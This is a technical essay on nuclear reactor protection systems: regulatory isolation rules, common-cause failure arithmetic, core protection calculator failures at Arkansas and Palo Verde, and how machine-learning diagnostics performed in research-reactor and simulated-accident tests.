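For example, with t = 20 milliseconds, n = 100, a = 0.002 milliseconds and w = 0.008 milliseconds, T is 21 milliseconds. Nothing that happens on the network can make T longer. The function processor must still complete the safety function on time if it can't reach the memory.

The guidance also accepts two-way communication between safety and non-safety equipment, under restrictions that would matter if a diagnostic also recalibrated sensors. No outside message may change the order in which a working safety processor carries out its instructions. A workstation that can alter setpoints must be physically restricted to one division at a time, by unplugging a cable or using a key switch; a software lock is not enough. Designers must also assume that the non-safety equipment can fail in addition to the single failure that the safety system already has to tolerate. A one-way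 link makes it easier to demonstrate that a design meets many of these requirements.

The NRC closed DI&C-ISG-04 and incorporated it into Revision 4 of Regulatory Guide 1.152 in July 2023, according to its *Interim Staff Guidance Associated with Digital Instrumentation & Controls*. That revision, *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), endorses most of IEEE 7-4.3.2-2016, which supplements IEEE 603 for programmable equipment. The draft published for comment in February 2023 kept the ban on redirecting a safety processor from outside and named a hardware one-way device as an acceptable way to deny outsiders electronic access to the safety system. Plants do not have to follow a regulatory guide, but they must meet the binding requirements behind it, including General Design Criterion 24, which limits connections between control and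 protection so that they do not significantly impair safety.

### Early failures of isolation devices

Isolation devices had a fairly good early record. Rohrdanz (1982), in *Signal Isolation Device and Stored Program Digital Computer Problems*, searched the roughly 21,000 event reports that American plants filed between January 1976 and June 1982. About 6000 involved instruments or controls. Eight concerned analog isolators and seven digital ones.

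Five of the analog reports came from the two units at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, where capacitors had degraded in devices that passed signals to the protection system. This made trip setpoints drift in the unsafe direction. The manufacturer replaced the capacitors with military-grade ones. An isolator on a branch that feeds only a diagnostic could not have shifted a setpoint this way, so an isolator's position matters as well as its quality. The digital reports covered nine failures of optical isolators, all at Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 2. In one case, a single lost bit tripped a channel.

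Rohrdanz found no report of an isolator letting a fault pass from its output back to its input. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than a test that applies a fault voltage to the output, because an isolator that has lost its isolation can keep passing signals normally until something fails on the output side.

### Reading all the channels at once

A single channel can't distinguish a drifting transmitter from a real change in pressure. With four channels, software can compare each reading with the average of the other three. If the readings have independent random errors with standard deviation σ, the difference has standard deviation

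σ√(1 + 1/3) ≈ 1.15σ

With σ = 4 psi, a drift of 20 psi in one transmitter is more than four standard deviations, regardless of the true pressure.

The comparison fails if all four transmitters drift together, because the differences between them stay the same. A model that also reads the temperature in the pressuriser could still detect the drift. The water and steam there are normally at boiling point, so their temperature determines their pressure, and the drifted readings would no longer match it. A learned diagnostic therefore works best when it reads many signals from all the channels, but designers separate the channels so that no single piece of equipment can affect them all.

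In DI&C-ISG-04, the NRC staff accepted that comparing sensors in different divisions gives useful information, but they wanted the comparison done outside the safety system. Inside it, the comparison could let one division influence another and would make the safety software more complex. The NRC's 2023 draft applies the same principle to equipment that tests a safety system. This equipment must have the same safety classification as the system, unless physical, electrical and communication independence ensure that no failure of the test can block the safety function. A learned diagnostic that met this condition could remain non-safety equipment, which would make it much easier to update.

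### What a read-only link leaves shared

A reliable one-way link prevents the diagnostic computer from sending a harmful message to the channels. But the two systems may still fail together, because the link doesn't protect them from faults in anything they share.

The diagnostic and the protection system usually share sensors. If a blocked pipe keeps a transmitter from registering a rise in pressure, both receive the same false reading. The diagnostic may detect that the reading disagrees with other signals, but it has no independent measurement of the pressure at that point.

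If the diagnostic computer and a protection channel share a power supply, a short circuit in the computer could lower the channel's voltage. In the trip circuits this would probably cause a false trip, but in the emergency cooling logic, which needs power to act, it could prevent cooling when it is needed. Separate supplies and fuses reduce the risk, though both supplies may still depend on one switchboard or one room's air conditioning.

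A diagnostic and a protection system may share assumptions even if they have no cable, sensor or power supply in common. Engineers choose the protection system's setpoints partly from simulations of accidents, and developers may train the diagnostic on the same simulations. An error in how fast pressure falls in a simulated pipe break could then affect both systems.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

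The simplest way to include shared causes in the arithmetic of voting is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed fraction β of each channel's failure probability p comes from causes that disable every channel at once. The rest, r = (1 − β)p, is independent. For a two-out-of-four vote,

P(missed trip) ≈ βp + 4r³(1 − r) + r⁴

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the shared part is 0.0005 and the independent part is about 0.0000034. The total is more than 120 times the 0.000004 calculated for fully independent channels, and over 99% of it comes from shared causes. Reducing the shared part to 0.000004 would require a β of 0.0004, so that only one channel failure in 2500 had a shared cause.

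The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (NUREG/CR-7313, June 2026) collects values of β from several industries. The table applies some of them to the same four channels, keeping p at 0.01.

| Equipment and source of the value | β | Missed trip |
|---|---|---|
| Hardwired safety system, offshore oil and gas | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| Programmable safety system, offshore oil and gas | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
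| Standard industrial controller, offshore oil and gas | 0.07 | 0.0007 |
| Identical software with identical inputs, Nordic nuclear studies | 1.0 | 0.01 |

With β = 1, four channels are no better than one. That value is reasonable for identical software, because copies of a program make the same mistake when they receive the same inputs, as would copies of one learned model. The offshore values of β rest largely on manufacturers' estimates and expert judgment. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, has proposed a β of 0.05 for digital equipment in nuclear plants, provided that engineers have first used its design method to deal with systematic errors.

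A shared cause does not always disable every channel, so the offshore handbook multiplies βp by a factor that depends on the voting rule. The factor is 2.0 for two out of three, 1.1 for two out of four and 0.3 for one out of four. With β = 0.05, the shared part becomes 0.001, 0.00055 and 0.00015 respectively. The voting rule therefore affects shared failures, but much less than it affects independent ones.

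Specialists disagree about whether such figures are meaningful for software. A programming error is always present and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise, so many engineers conclude that it has no failure rate and that data from other designs can't supply one. Risk analysts reply that the conditions arise with some probability, which they can try to estimate. Leaving shared software errors out of a calculation amounts to setting their probability at zero, which partly supports the analysts, but any value of β for a new learned diagnostic would be a guess.

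### Operating experience with digital equipment

For NUREG/CR-7313, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory searched two American databases for failures of digital instruments and controls. One holds the event reports that plants must file with the NRC, and the other is an industry database that includes many events that are less serious.

| | Reports to the NRC | Industry database |
|---|---|---|
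| Years | 2016–2023 | 1997–2023 |
| Records searched | 1580 | 2104 |
| Digital failures | 43 | 636 (potential) |
| Involving hardware | 23 | 489 |
| Involving software | 20 | 178 |
| Main known hardware causes | Design, human error | Ageing |
| Main known software causes | Design and modelling, logic settings, configuration | Software and programming errors, configuration |

In the industry database, 31 events involved both hardware and software, so the two counts add up to more than 636. The cause is unknown for 88.5% of the hardware failures and 61.2% of the software failures. In the more informative reports to the NRC, design problems, which include manufacturing and installation errors, account for about 35% of the hardware failures, and design and modelling errors account for 45% of the software failures. Identical channels are likely to share these kinds of causes.

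The digital share of all reports to the NRC rose from 1.37% in 2016 (5 of 364) to 5.56% in 2023 (8 of 144), mainly because the total number of reports fell. Digital failures caused 19 of about 340 unexpected reactor trips, or 5.6%. Only about 7% of the 43 digital failures were in reactor protection systems, and many more were in turbine and feedwater controls.

Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) warn against treating the frequency of events as a measure of risk in the companion conference paper, *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*. More than half of the failures in the industry database were in radiation monitors and plant process computers, which mostly inform staff and do not trip the reactor. The databases also lack consistent records of how many devices were in service, how long they ran and how often they were called on to act. Without these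 figures, the event counts aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, let alone β.

In earlier studies reviewed in NUREG/CR-7313, researchers looked for shared failures more directly. In a 2008 study of events from 1987 to 2006, EPRI found that 27 of 49 events in safety-related digital systems involved a defect common to redundant channels. None had disabled a whole safety system. A common defect can exist in every channel without causing them to fail together, so 27 out of 49 is not an estimate of β. Brookhaven National Laboratory later reviewed 97 digital events from 2005 to 2016 and classed 18 as potential or confirmed common-cause failures.

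In the EPRI cases, the only potential software failure of a whole safety system came from an automatic self-test that engineers had added to make the system more reliable. A design flaw in the self-test could have blocked safety injection signals under certain conditions, although operators could still have started the injection by hand. This case supports the NRC staff's preference for keeping diagnostic functions outside the safety system where possible.

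### Whether a learned diagnostic counts as diverse

Diversity is the use of different principles, designs or equipment so that one flaw does not defeat every layer. Criterion 22 requires it in protection systems as far as practical. A learned diagnostic works quite differently from a bistable, but whether it adds diversity depends on the flaw.

| Flaw in the protection system | Would the diagnostic probably avoid it? |
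|---|---|
| Faulty bistable or relay | Yes, if it takes its signal before that point |
| Error in the digital trip software | Yes, if it shares no code or hardware |
| One drifting transmitter | Often, by comparison with other signals |
| All transmitters of one type drifting together | Only if other quantities reveal the drift |
| Error in the accident simulations | No, if developers trained it on those simulations |

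Suppose that a plant allowed the diagnostic to trip the reactor as a backup, in addition to the existing channels. Let c be the probability that the diagnostic misses a real demand, given that the protection system has already missed it. Then

P(both miss) = P(protection misses) × c

Suppose a protection system fails on 0.05% of demands, a probability of 0.0005, and a diagnostic misses 1% of demands in tests. The probability that both fail is 0.0005 × c, where c is the probability that the diagnostic misses a demand on which the protection system fails. If their errors are independent, c is 0.01 and the probability that both fail is 0.000005. But if half of the protection system's failures come from sensors or assumptions that also mislead the diagnostic, c is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.505, and that probability is about 0.00025. The diagnostic then roughly halves the risk instead of reducing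 it a hundredfold. Making the model ten times as accurate would lower c only to 0.5005, so its developers would reduce the risk far more by changing its inputs or training data.

A diagnostic with fewer inputs can be more diverse from the protection system. The trip signals already include both low coolant flow and loss of electrical supply to the coolant pumps, so a power failure can trip the reactor through either signal. A diagnostic that reads every available signal depends partly on the sensors used for both trips. To be diverse from the low-flow trip, it would have to use inputs such as the pumps' motor current and vibration instead of the flow transmitters. This would probably make it worse at detecting some faults. A plant might therefore need two models, one with many inputs to guide maintenance and one with a few separate inputs as a backup.

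Training data raises a similar problem. When engineers derive a setpoint from simulated accidents, they add a margin for error, so the setpoint may still work if the real pressure rises somewhat faster than simulated. A classifier trained on the same simulations has no such margin unless its developers vary the simulated accidents. The classifier might therefore be more sensitive to simulation errors than the setpoint is, in which case it would fail as a backup when the plant needed one.

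An anomaly detector trained only on records of healthy operation doesn't depend on accident simulations, so it is more diverse in this respect, even if it uses the same sensors. But it can detect only that the plant has departed from normal operation, which also happens in many harmless events. Developers could instead train a classifier with a second simulation program written by a different team. That would protect against programming errors in the first program, but both teams may have based their equations on the same experiments.

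## Computed diagnosis inside the trip decision

Some protection systems already trip on an inferred quantity. At Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 2, a pressurised-water reactor that began commercial operation in 1980, computers in the trip channels calculate how close the fuel is to overheating, which no instrument can measure directly. The trip therefore depends on a model of the reactor core, although engineers wrote the model's equations and it did not learn them from data. The model's record shows what can go wrong when a calculation replaces a simple comparison between a measurement and a limit.

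### A limit that no instrument can measure

Boiling water cools a fuel rod well as long as the bubbles leave its surface. The heat flux is the heat passing through each unit of that surface. Above a critical value, the bubbles merge into a film of steam that insulates the rod, and its metal cladding can overheat within seconds. Engineers express the margin as the departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR). At height z in a cooling channel,

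DNBR(z) = q_crit(z) / q(z)

where q is the actual heat flux and q_crit the critical one. The lowest ratio anywhere in the core is the one that matters, and at a ratio of 1 the film can form.

The critical heat flux depends on pressure, flow, coolant temperature and the distribution of power. Designers could set a separate limit on each measurement, but each limit would have to assume unfavorable values for the others. The reactor would then often trip with plenty of margin left. Calculating the ratio lets the reactor run at higher power with the same protection.

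Each of the four channels at Arkansas has its own computer, called a core protection calculator. According to the NRC, these were the first digital computers used in the trip logic of an American reactor. *Functional Design Requirement for a Core Protection Calculator* (1985), by the reactor's designer, Combustion Engineering, lists the inputs to each calculator.

| Input | Signals per channel | Main use |
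|---|---|---|
| Speed of the coolant pumps | 4 | Coolant flow |
| Temperature of water entering the core | 2 | Cooling conditions and thermal power |
| Temperature of water leaving the core | 2 | Thermal power |
| Pressure in the pressuriser | 1 | Boiling conditions |
| Neutron detectors outside the core | 3 | Power and its distribution by height |
| Control rod positions | 23 | Local peaks in power |
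| Penalty factors for misaligned rods | 2 | Extra allowance in the result |

A channel trips if the DNBR is too low or if the power per unit length of a fuel rod is high enough to threaten melting at its centre. The DNBR limit is set so that, at the limit, there is at least a 95% probability, with 95% confidence, that the most severely heated coolant channel avoids the steam film.

### How the calculators work

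The full calculation is too slow for the fastest accidents, so the designers divided the work between four programs:

- POWER estimates the distribution of power in the core from the neutron detectors and rod positions.
- STATIC calculates the DNBR in detail along the hottest channel.
- UPDATE adjusts the last detailed result for later changes in temperature, pressure and neutron power.
- FLOW calculates the coolant flow and projects the DNBR from the rate at which the flow is changing.

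In its simplest form, such a projection is

D(t + Δ) ≈ D(t) + Δ × dD/dt

where D is the DNBR and Δ is how far ahead the program looks. If the pumps lose power and the ratio is 1.8 but falling by 0.3 a second, the projection for one second ahead is 1.5. The channel can therefore trip before the margin is gone.

A fifth program compares the results with the trip limits. It also trips the channel if the reactor leaves the range of conditions the engineers analysed, or if the computer detects an internal fault, such as a division by zero, a memory error or a program that misses its deadline. After a restart, the channel stays tripped until the calculation has settled.

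Misaligned rods distort the power around them, so in the original design two further computers check the rod positions and send penalty factors to all four calculators. Each calculator normally applies the more conservative of the two factors, so a misalignment reported by either computer moves the calculator closer to a trip, even if the other computer does not report it.

This approach also causes more false trips. In August 1979, dirty contacts on an input card at Arkansas produced false penalty factors that tripped the reactor, as Rohrdanz recounts. One faulty rod computer could trip the reactor because it fed every channel. When the Palo Verde plant in Arizona later replaced its calculators, the new design gave each channel its own pair of rod computers. With this design, a false penalty factor would affect only one channel, according to Mauldin (2003), in *Response to Request for Additional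 Information to Proposed Amendment to Technical Specifications*, written for the plant's operator, Arizona Public Service.

### Specification, testing and licensing

The 1985 requirements assign the functional design and the implementation to separate groups at Combustion Engineering. The requirements also specify how often each program runs and how accurately the equipment must convert each signal; for pressure, the allowed error is 6 psi. No program may change another's inputs during a calculation. Operators can change only a limited set of constants, and only after activating a manual interlock.

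Combustion Engineering tested software changes in two stages. Engineers first checked the individual modules. They then ran the assembled system through a wide range of inputs and simulated accidents, and compared its outputs with those of a separate Fortran simulation. A difference could expose a coding mistake or a timing problem. But the comparison could miss an error in the functional requirements, because both programs could implement it and produce matching outputs.

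The NRC had to license the first calculators before it had a standard method for reviewing such software. In 1982, the American Nuclear Society and the IEEE approved a standard for designing and validating computers in safety systems, and the NRC endorsed it in 1985 in the first version of Regulatory Guide 1.152. By 1991 the agency's research programme also covered licensing needs for "Artificial Intelligence Systems".

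Palo Verde's replacement used the design in Westinghouse's *Common Qualified Platform Core Protection Calculator System* (2000). During analysis and testing, engineers found that the new hardware would respond too slowly in some accidents. They therefore ran the power-distribution program every 0.25 seconds instead of every second, and UPDATE every 50 milliseconds instead of every 100. According to Mauldin, they also corrected a coding error inherited from the old software. The timing problem was relatively easy to find because engineers could check the system against numerical response-time requirements.

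### Faults in service

The first calculators were unreliable. Rohrdanz found 26 computer problems at Arkansas in reports filed up to June 1982, 16 of them with no established cause or correction. Staff often restarted the computer, found that it passed its tests and returned it to service. Many of the faults tripped only the affected channel, so they reduced the plant's ability to tolerate further false signals more than they reduced its protection.

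Tripping on internal faults could also shut down the reactor unnecessarily. On 25 July 1986, Palo Verde Unit 2 tripped after a calculator registered an arithmetic fault that the plant classed as invalid, according to Palo Verde's *Invalid Floating Point Fault in Core Protection Calculator Causes Reactor Trip* (1986). One channel can't trip the reactor alone, so another was presumably already tripped.

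*Risk implications of digital reactor protection system operating experience* (Bickel, 2008) presents the longest record, covering about 1.27 million hours (145 years) of operation at seven American plants from 1984 to 2006.

| Events in the review | Number | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| All events | 141 | 1 year |
| Events with some common cause | 26 | 5.6 years |
| More severe common-cause events | 6 | 24 years |

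The intervals are per plant and equal the total operating time divided by the number of events. Most of the 26 common-cause events involved redundant sensors or channels that were out of calibration, which temporarily degraded part of the trip function. Bickel found that most of these events were not unique to digital systems, since analog channels also depend on calibration.

The more severe events mainly involved constants, which are numbers in the calculation that staff have to update as the fuel burns or when technicians recalibrate the instruments. In these events, staff loaded the same incorrect set of constants into every redundant computer, so all four could run without a fault and still produce the same wrong answer.

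The 1985 requirements call for a check that each constant lies within a permitted range. Such a check would reject 15 where 1.5 belongs, but probably not 1.4. Staff at Arkansas discovered a similar problem in November 1981. The DNBR calculations lacked the correct penalty factors, and the reactor at first seemed to have been running outside its permitted region. Rohrdanz adds that a later analysis found only a small effect on the margin and no operation outside the region.

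These counts include only faults that someone noticed and reported. A design error that matters only after several unusual failures could remain in every channel for years without affecting normal operation.

### The software error at Palo Verde Unit 2

In 2005, Palo Verde Unit 2 had to shut down because of an error in its new core protection calculators. The plant's report to the NRC, number 529-2005-004, is dated 10 October 2005. Nuclear Engineering International lists it as *Technical specification required shutdown due to core protection calculators inoperable*. The technical specifications are the part of the licence that sets the conditions for running the plant.

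A different shutdown, easily confused with this one, began the next day. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for October 12, 2005* (2005) records that Units 2 and 3 both started shutting down on the afternoon of 11 October. That shutdown concerned the emergency cooling system, not the calculators.

The calculator error is probably the one that Bickel describes as a latent design-change error introduced in a software update. It would have prevented proper operation if three of the four sensors of one type had failed. This suggests that when a sensor failed, the software kept using an old or substitute value instead of tripping that sensor's channel. If each failure had tripped its channel, two failures would have been enough to trip the reactor. A channel using an old or substitute value may not detect a dangerous condition. Because two channels must vote to trip the reactor, the remaining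 channels can still trip it after two such failures, but not after three.

| Sensors of one type that have failed | Failed input trips its channel | Failed input leaves its channel running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One more vote trips the reactor | Two of the other three must respond |
| 2 | Reactor trips | Both remaining channels must respond |
| 3 | Reactor trips | Protection from this type of sensor is lost |

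The replacement software therefore probably left a channel running when it should have tripped. Such a mistake could arise under the older requirements, which specify an alarm when a sensor fails and a trip when the processor detects certain faults in itself. A failed input card could be treated as either kind of fault, since the sensor still works but its reading no longer reaches the program. The detailed rules for failed sensors were proprietary, and Combustion Engineering removed them from the published version.

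This would also explain why testing missed the error. Engineers usually derive test cases from the specification of the new software. If that specification leaves out a trip that the old design required, the software can pass every test without having that trip. Ordinary operation wouldn't reveal the omission either, because three sensors of one type rarely fail together. Writing a second program might not have helped, because EPRI notes that diversity is of limited value against errors in requirements, since two teams can correctly implement the same mistaken requirement.

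Two years earlier, NRC staff had asked whether a software error would make all four channels inoperable. Mauldin replied that the operator would judge each error individually, and that an error that was common to the software and in the unsafe direction would require an evaluation of the channels. In 2005 the protection would probably have worked unless several sensors failed, but the plant still had to shut down.

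### Sensor diagnosis that changes the vote

At Palo Verde, the problem was what a channel did after losing an input. Software that looks for bad sensors raises the same problem earlier, because it may also reject a working sensor. If the software can bypass or trip a channel, its diagnosis changes the voting logic.

The effect depends on the true condition of the channel. In the table, each of the other three channels still has a 1% probability of each kind of failure. The first figure in each cell applies before the software acts, and the second applies afterwards.

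| Channel's true condition | Software's action | Missed trip | False trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Bypass | 0.000004 → 0.0003 | 0.0006 → 0.0003 |
| Working | Trip | 0.000004 → 0.000001 | 0.0006 → 0.03 |
| Unable to trip | Bypass | 0.0003 → 0.0003 | 0.0003 → 0.0003 |
| Unable to trip | Trip | 0.0003 → 0.000001 | 0.0003 → 0.03 |
| Stuck in trip | Bypass | 0.000001 → 0.0003 | 0.03 → 0.0003 |

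Bypassing a channel never lowers the probability of a missed trip. If the channel can't trip, a trip already requires votes from two of the other three, and a bypass doesn't change that. A bypass is useful for preventing false trips from a channel that is stuck in trip or likely to give false signals.

If the software wrongly bypasses a working channel, a missed trip becomes about 75 times as likely while the bypass lasts. If such a bypass were in place 1% of the time, the average probability of a missed trip would rise from 0.000004 to 0.000007. With two channels wrongly bypassed, both of the others would have to respond, and the probability would be 0.02. With three bypassed, the remaining channel could not supply the two votes needed for a trip. A single model that reads all four channels could wrongly bypass several of them with one mistake, so any automatic bypass needs a limit enforced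 outside the model.

These figures also assume that wrong verdicts are unrelated to accidents. That may not be true, because disagreement between channels can be the first sign of an accident as well as of a bad sensor. Neutron detectors outside the core respond mostly to the fuel nearest them. Suppose a fault with one control rod raises the power on one side, and only two of the four channels register the danger. Software that checks sensors against each other might classify the highest reading as faulty and bypass it. Only one channel would then be calling for a trip, so the reactor would keep running even if all the equipment worked.

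Software can have the same effect without a formal bypass, by changing the number that a channel compares with its setpoint. The NRC's *Digital Instrumentation & Control Training* (2007) describes Teleperm XS, a digital protection platform in which four sets of equipment share their readings. In each set, the Signal Online Validation function compares the readings and produces one representative value.

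Whether a channel trips can depend on which value the software compares with the setpoint. Suppose three transmitters read 2390 psig and a fourth is stuck at 1700. The average is 2217.5 psig, well below the Westinghouse trip setpoint of 2385, although three of the four readings are above it. The second-highest reading, 2390, would trip the channel. For a high-pressure trip, using the second-highest reading gives the same result as a two-out-of-four vote. An average works only if the software first removes the bad reading correctly.

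Palo Verde's new calculators had a similar function. Each control rod has two position transmitters, and if one failed, the calculators could use the other in its place. According to Mauldin, Westinghouse disabled the feature at the operator's request until it had gone through the appropriate regulatory review. Substitution could keep a channel in service, but two rod computers relying on the same transmitter would no longer check each other.

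People's decisions also change the vote. When a calculator loses power and restarts, its channel trips. Under Palo Verde's alarm procedure, the operators then bypass the channel's DNBR and power-density trips so that one more false signal would not shut down the plant. But the operators are responding to a known event, and they declare the channel inoperable and follow the licence's rules for restoring it. A diagnostic that silently discards a reading could have the same effect on the vote without any of those controls.

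### A learned formula for the boiling limit

Developers could also use machine learning inside the DNBR calculation. The critical heat flux already comes from a formula fitted to experiments, because theory alone does not predict it well enough. A neural network could replace that formula without changing the rest of the calculator.

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) set up a benchmark to compare such models. It uses an NRC database of nearly 25,000 measurements of critical heat flux, made with water flowing through uniformly heated vertical tubes. Participants train models to predict critical heat flux from quantities such as pressure, flow, steam content and tube size, and can compare the results with an established lookup table based on the same kind of data. Neural networks have generally predicted held-out measurements more accurately than the table.

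Better predictions on tube data do not show that a model would improve reactor trip decisions, because fuel assemblies have spacer grids, neighbouring rods and uneven heating, all of which affect the steam film. The existing calculators apply correction factors for non-uniform heating, and a model trained only on tubes would still need corrections or data from rod bundles. If measurements from one experiment appear in both the training and test sets, the model may also score well by learning the peculiarities of that experiment. Holding out whole experiments gives a harder and more useful test.

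More accurate predictions would let a plant lower its DNBR limit. Let r be the measured critical heat flux divided by the predicted one, and suppose that r follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation s. The limit L that gives 95% probability with 95% confidence is then

L = 1 / (1 − ks)

where k depends on the number of tests and is about 1.93 for 100 independent ones. If a conventional formula has s = 0.07, the limit is 1.16. If a learned model reduces s to 0.04, the limit falls to 1.08, and the hottest part of the core could run with about 7% more heat flux.

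But the lower limit is justified only if the errors in the reactor are as small as those in the tests. If s is 0.07 under reactor conditions, the chance of forming a steam film at the new limit is nearly 14%, instead of about 3%. All four channels would use the same model, so the vote would not reduce this risk. Taking the lower of the learned and conventional predictions would prevent the model from delaying a trip, but the plant would give up most of the extra power.

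Much of the calculators' design would carry over to a learned formula. The channel could trip when an input left the range of the training data, when the program missed its deadline or when the computer failed a self-check. Engineers could also test the formula more thoroughly than a diagnostic with 50 inputs. A model with five inputs and 50 test values for each has 312.5 million combinations, which a computer making a million predictions a second could run in just over five minutes. Engineers could look for sudden jumps or physically implausible trends in the predictions, although they would have measurements to check only a small fraction of them.

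The model's internal numbers would be like the constants that caused trouble in service, but there would be far more of them. Palo Verde's replacement calculators verify a checksum, a number calculated from the stored software, before a channel returns to service. A checksum can detect that a copy of the model is corrupted, but not that the model was badly trained. An engineer also could not judge most of the model's numbers individually, as one can with a flow constant or a calibration factor.

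A new formula would also start without an operating record, because the 1.27 million hours in Bickel's review are evidence about particular software and how staff maintained it. The review also suggests that a better formula would do little for reliability, since most of the common-cause events came from calibration and the more severe ones mainly from incorrect constants. A learned formula would fix neither problem, so the main reason to adopt one would be to run the reactor at higher power.

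## What learned diagnostics have detected in tests

Researchers have tested learned diagnostics on recordings from a small reactor, on simulated accidents and on working fusion devices. Most tests use the kinds of faults the developers expected, but a protection system matters most in rare, severe and unforeseen events. For many tests, researchers also report false alarms as a fraction of samples, which can obscure how often an alarm would sound. For example, an error rate of 0.1% on healthy data means 3.6 wrong decisions an hour for a detector that decides every second, but 0.12 for one that decides every 30 seconds.

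### Three tests on data from the PUR-1 reactor

PUR-1, a 10-kilowatt research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, has fully digital instruments and controls, so researchers can record about 2000 signals from it. Purdue researchers published three tests on these data in 2025. Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025), in *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data*, looked for abnormal readings from radiation detectors. Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025), in *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, looked for false data that an attacker might substitute for real signals. Dahm, Vasili and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization*, tried to distinguish cyberattacks from other faults.

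| | Radiation detectors | False reactor signals | Cyber events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 4 radiation detectors, 2 neutron signals | 8 signals for neutrons and control rods | 67 plant signals, 11 network signals |
| Normal data | About 14 hours | About 56 hours, 60% of it for training | About 56 hours of plant signals, less for the network |
| Faults | Drift and spikes added to one 300-second recording | Recorded shutdowns spliced into recordings at power | Edited recordings and staged flooding of the network |
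| Detected | 95% accuracy on one spike | About 81% of altered seconds | 99.5% of abnormal windows |
| False alarms | Not given | 0.8% of seconds in normal operation | None in 37,560 windows |
| Delay | About 3 seconds for one spike | Not given; averages over 5 and 60 seconds | Not given; 20-second windows |

None of the faults was a real failure of the reactor's equipment. The network flooding was real traffic, but the researchers generated it themselves.

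For the radiation detectors, Vasili and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses measurements into fewer numbers and then reconstructs them. An added mechanism gives each sensor and each second a weight, and an unusual weight indicates a fault. When one sensor drifted, its average weight over time was about 0.145, compared with 0.17 for the others. The researchers describe no alarm threshold for these weights, so a false-alarm rate cannot be calculated. They report 95% accuracy for a 50-second spike, but the model got the first three and last two seconds wrong, which would make the accuracy 90%.

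The test also showed an advantage over a fixed limit. Radiation above the reactor pool normally rises with power, and the model flagged a slightly high reading there when power had not risen. It accepted a similar reading when the neutron count was also high. But the researchers had inserted that second reading too, so the model missed a fault because it relied on the same correlation that helps it avoid false alarms.

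In the false-data test, the altered signals showed the reactor shutting down while it was still at power. The model predicts the neutron count five seconds ahead and raises an alarm if its average error over 5 or 60 seconds is too large. Most of the seconds it missed came at the start of a substitution, when the false data still resembled the real data. The model detected every attack once the false power began to fall, so the 81% figure understates its ability to detect attacks. During 11 genuine trips, it wrongly flagged only about 13 of 1560 seconds.

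In normal operation, the false-alarm rate of 0.8% comes to about 29 flagged seconds an hour. Several of these could belong to one alarm, but Dahm and colleagues do not count separate alarms. In their hardest test, they replaced five of the eight signals and left the indications of rod movement unchanged. An attacker who replaced all eight with a recording of a real shutdown would probably escape detection, because the model had learned to treat such shutdowns as normal.

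The cyber-event test used three classifiers, each a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The first looked for abnormal plant signals, the second for network flooding and the third for false data. Every abnormal plant state was a simulated failure of the manual trip. The researchers took normal recordings and marked the trip button as pressed every 20 seconds, while the reactor kept running as before. A simple rule that raised an alarm when someone pressed the button but the rods did not move would probably have done as well. The final test of all three classifiers together included only three windows with false data but no flooding.

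The researchers then combined a flood with false data in two other channels, a combination absent from the training data. The network classifier made no errors. The first classifier missed 361 of 1540 abnormal windows, or 23%, compared with 0.5% before. The third labeled all 7522 windows as false data, which was wrong for 5981 of them. These errors occurred on only a variation of a known attack, so near-perfect scores on familiar faults are weak evidence of performance on unforeseen ones.

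Even a test with no false alarms leaves a wide range of possible rates. If alarms occur at random at an average rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. The 95% upper limit is therefore

λ ≈ 3 / T

The 37,560 normal windows, one second apart, cover about 10.4 hours, so the upper limit is 0.29 false alarms an hour, or about seven a day. Developers would need three years of operation without a false alarm to show, with the same confidence, that a detector gives at most one a year.

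### Diagnosing simulated accidents

Developers can simulate accidents that they could never stage in a reactor. *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example, a test of the system (NAMAC) on a simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho that closed in 1994. NAMAC diagnoses a fault, predicts the effect of possible responses and recommends one to the operators.

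The simulated fault was a partial loss of coolant flow. One neural network used three sodium temperatures to estimate the highest temperature at the centre of the fuel, which the reactor's sensors were assumed not to measure directly. Another predicted how high that temperature would rise for each possible speed of the second coolant pump. The researchers trained the networks on 1024 simulated transients, combining 32 speeds of the second pump with 32 temperatures at which it would respond. The first pump slowed down in the same way in all of them, so the training data covered only one version of the accident.

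In the main demonstration, the first pump lost half its speed over 50 seconds. Ten seconds after the fault began, NAMAC recommended running the second pump at 150% of normal speed. The fuel then reached 655.5°C, below the limit of 685°C. It would have reached 698.8°C if the operators had done nothing. NAMAC had predicted 664.1°C, a fairly small error on the cautious side.

The researchers then varied how fast the first pump slowed down. NAMAC classified every outcome correctly as safe or unsafe when the rate matched the training data. When the pump slowed faster, which makes the accident more severe, NAMAC predicted safe temperatures in a significant share of the unsafe cases. Lin and colleagues had switched off a separate check that recommends a trip when the temperature departs too far from the prediction. The check might have helped NAMAC recover from some of these errors, but it relies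 on the same network to estimate the fuel temperature.

The test conditions were also favourable. The sensors had negligible errors, NAMAC was given the accident's start time, and the simulator paused while NAMAC calculated. The results therefore do not include the time needed to detect an accident or any false alarms during normal running.

For the same project, Lee (2020), in *Development of the Machine Learning-based Safety Significant Factor Inference Model*, added 5% random noise to simulated measurements. A network that used the recent history of the signals still estimated the fuel temperature to within 1%. It also worked for pump conditions up to 20% outside the training range, but its estimates were poor much further out.

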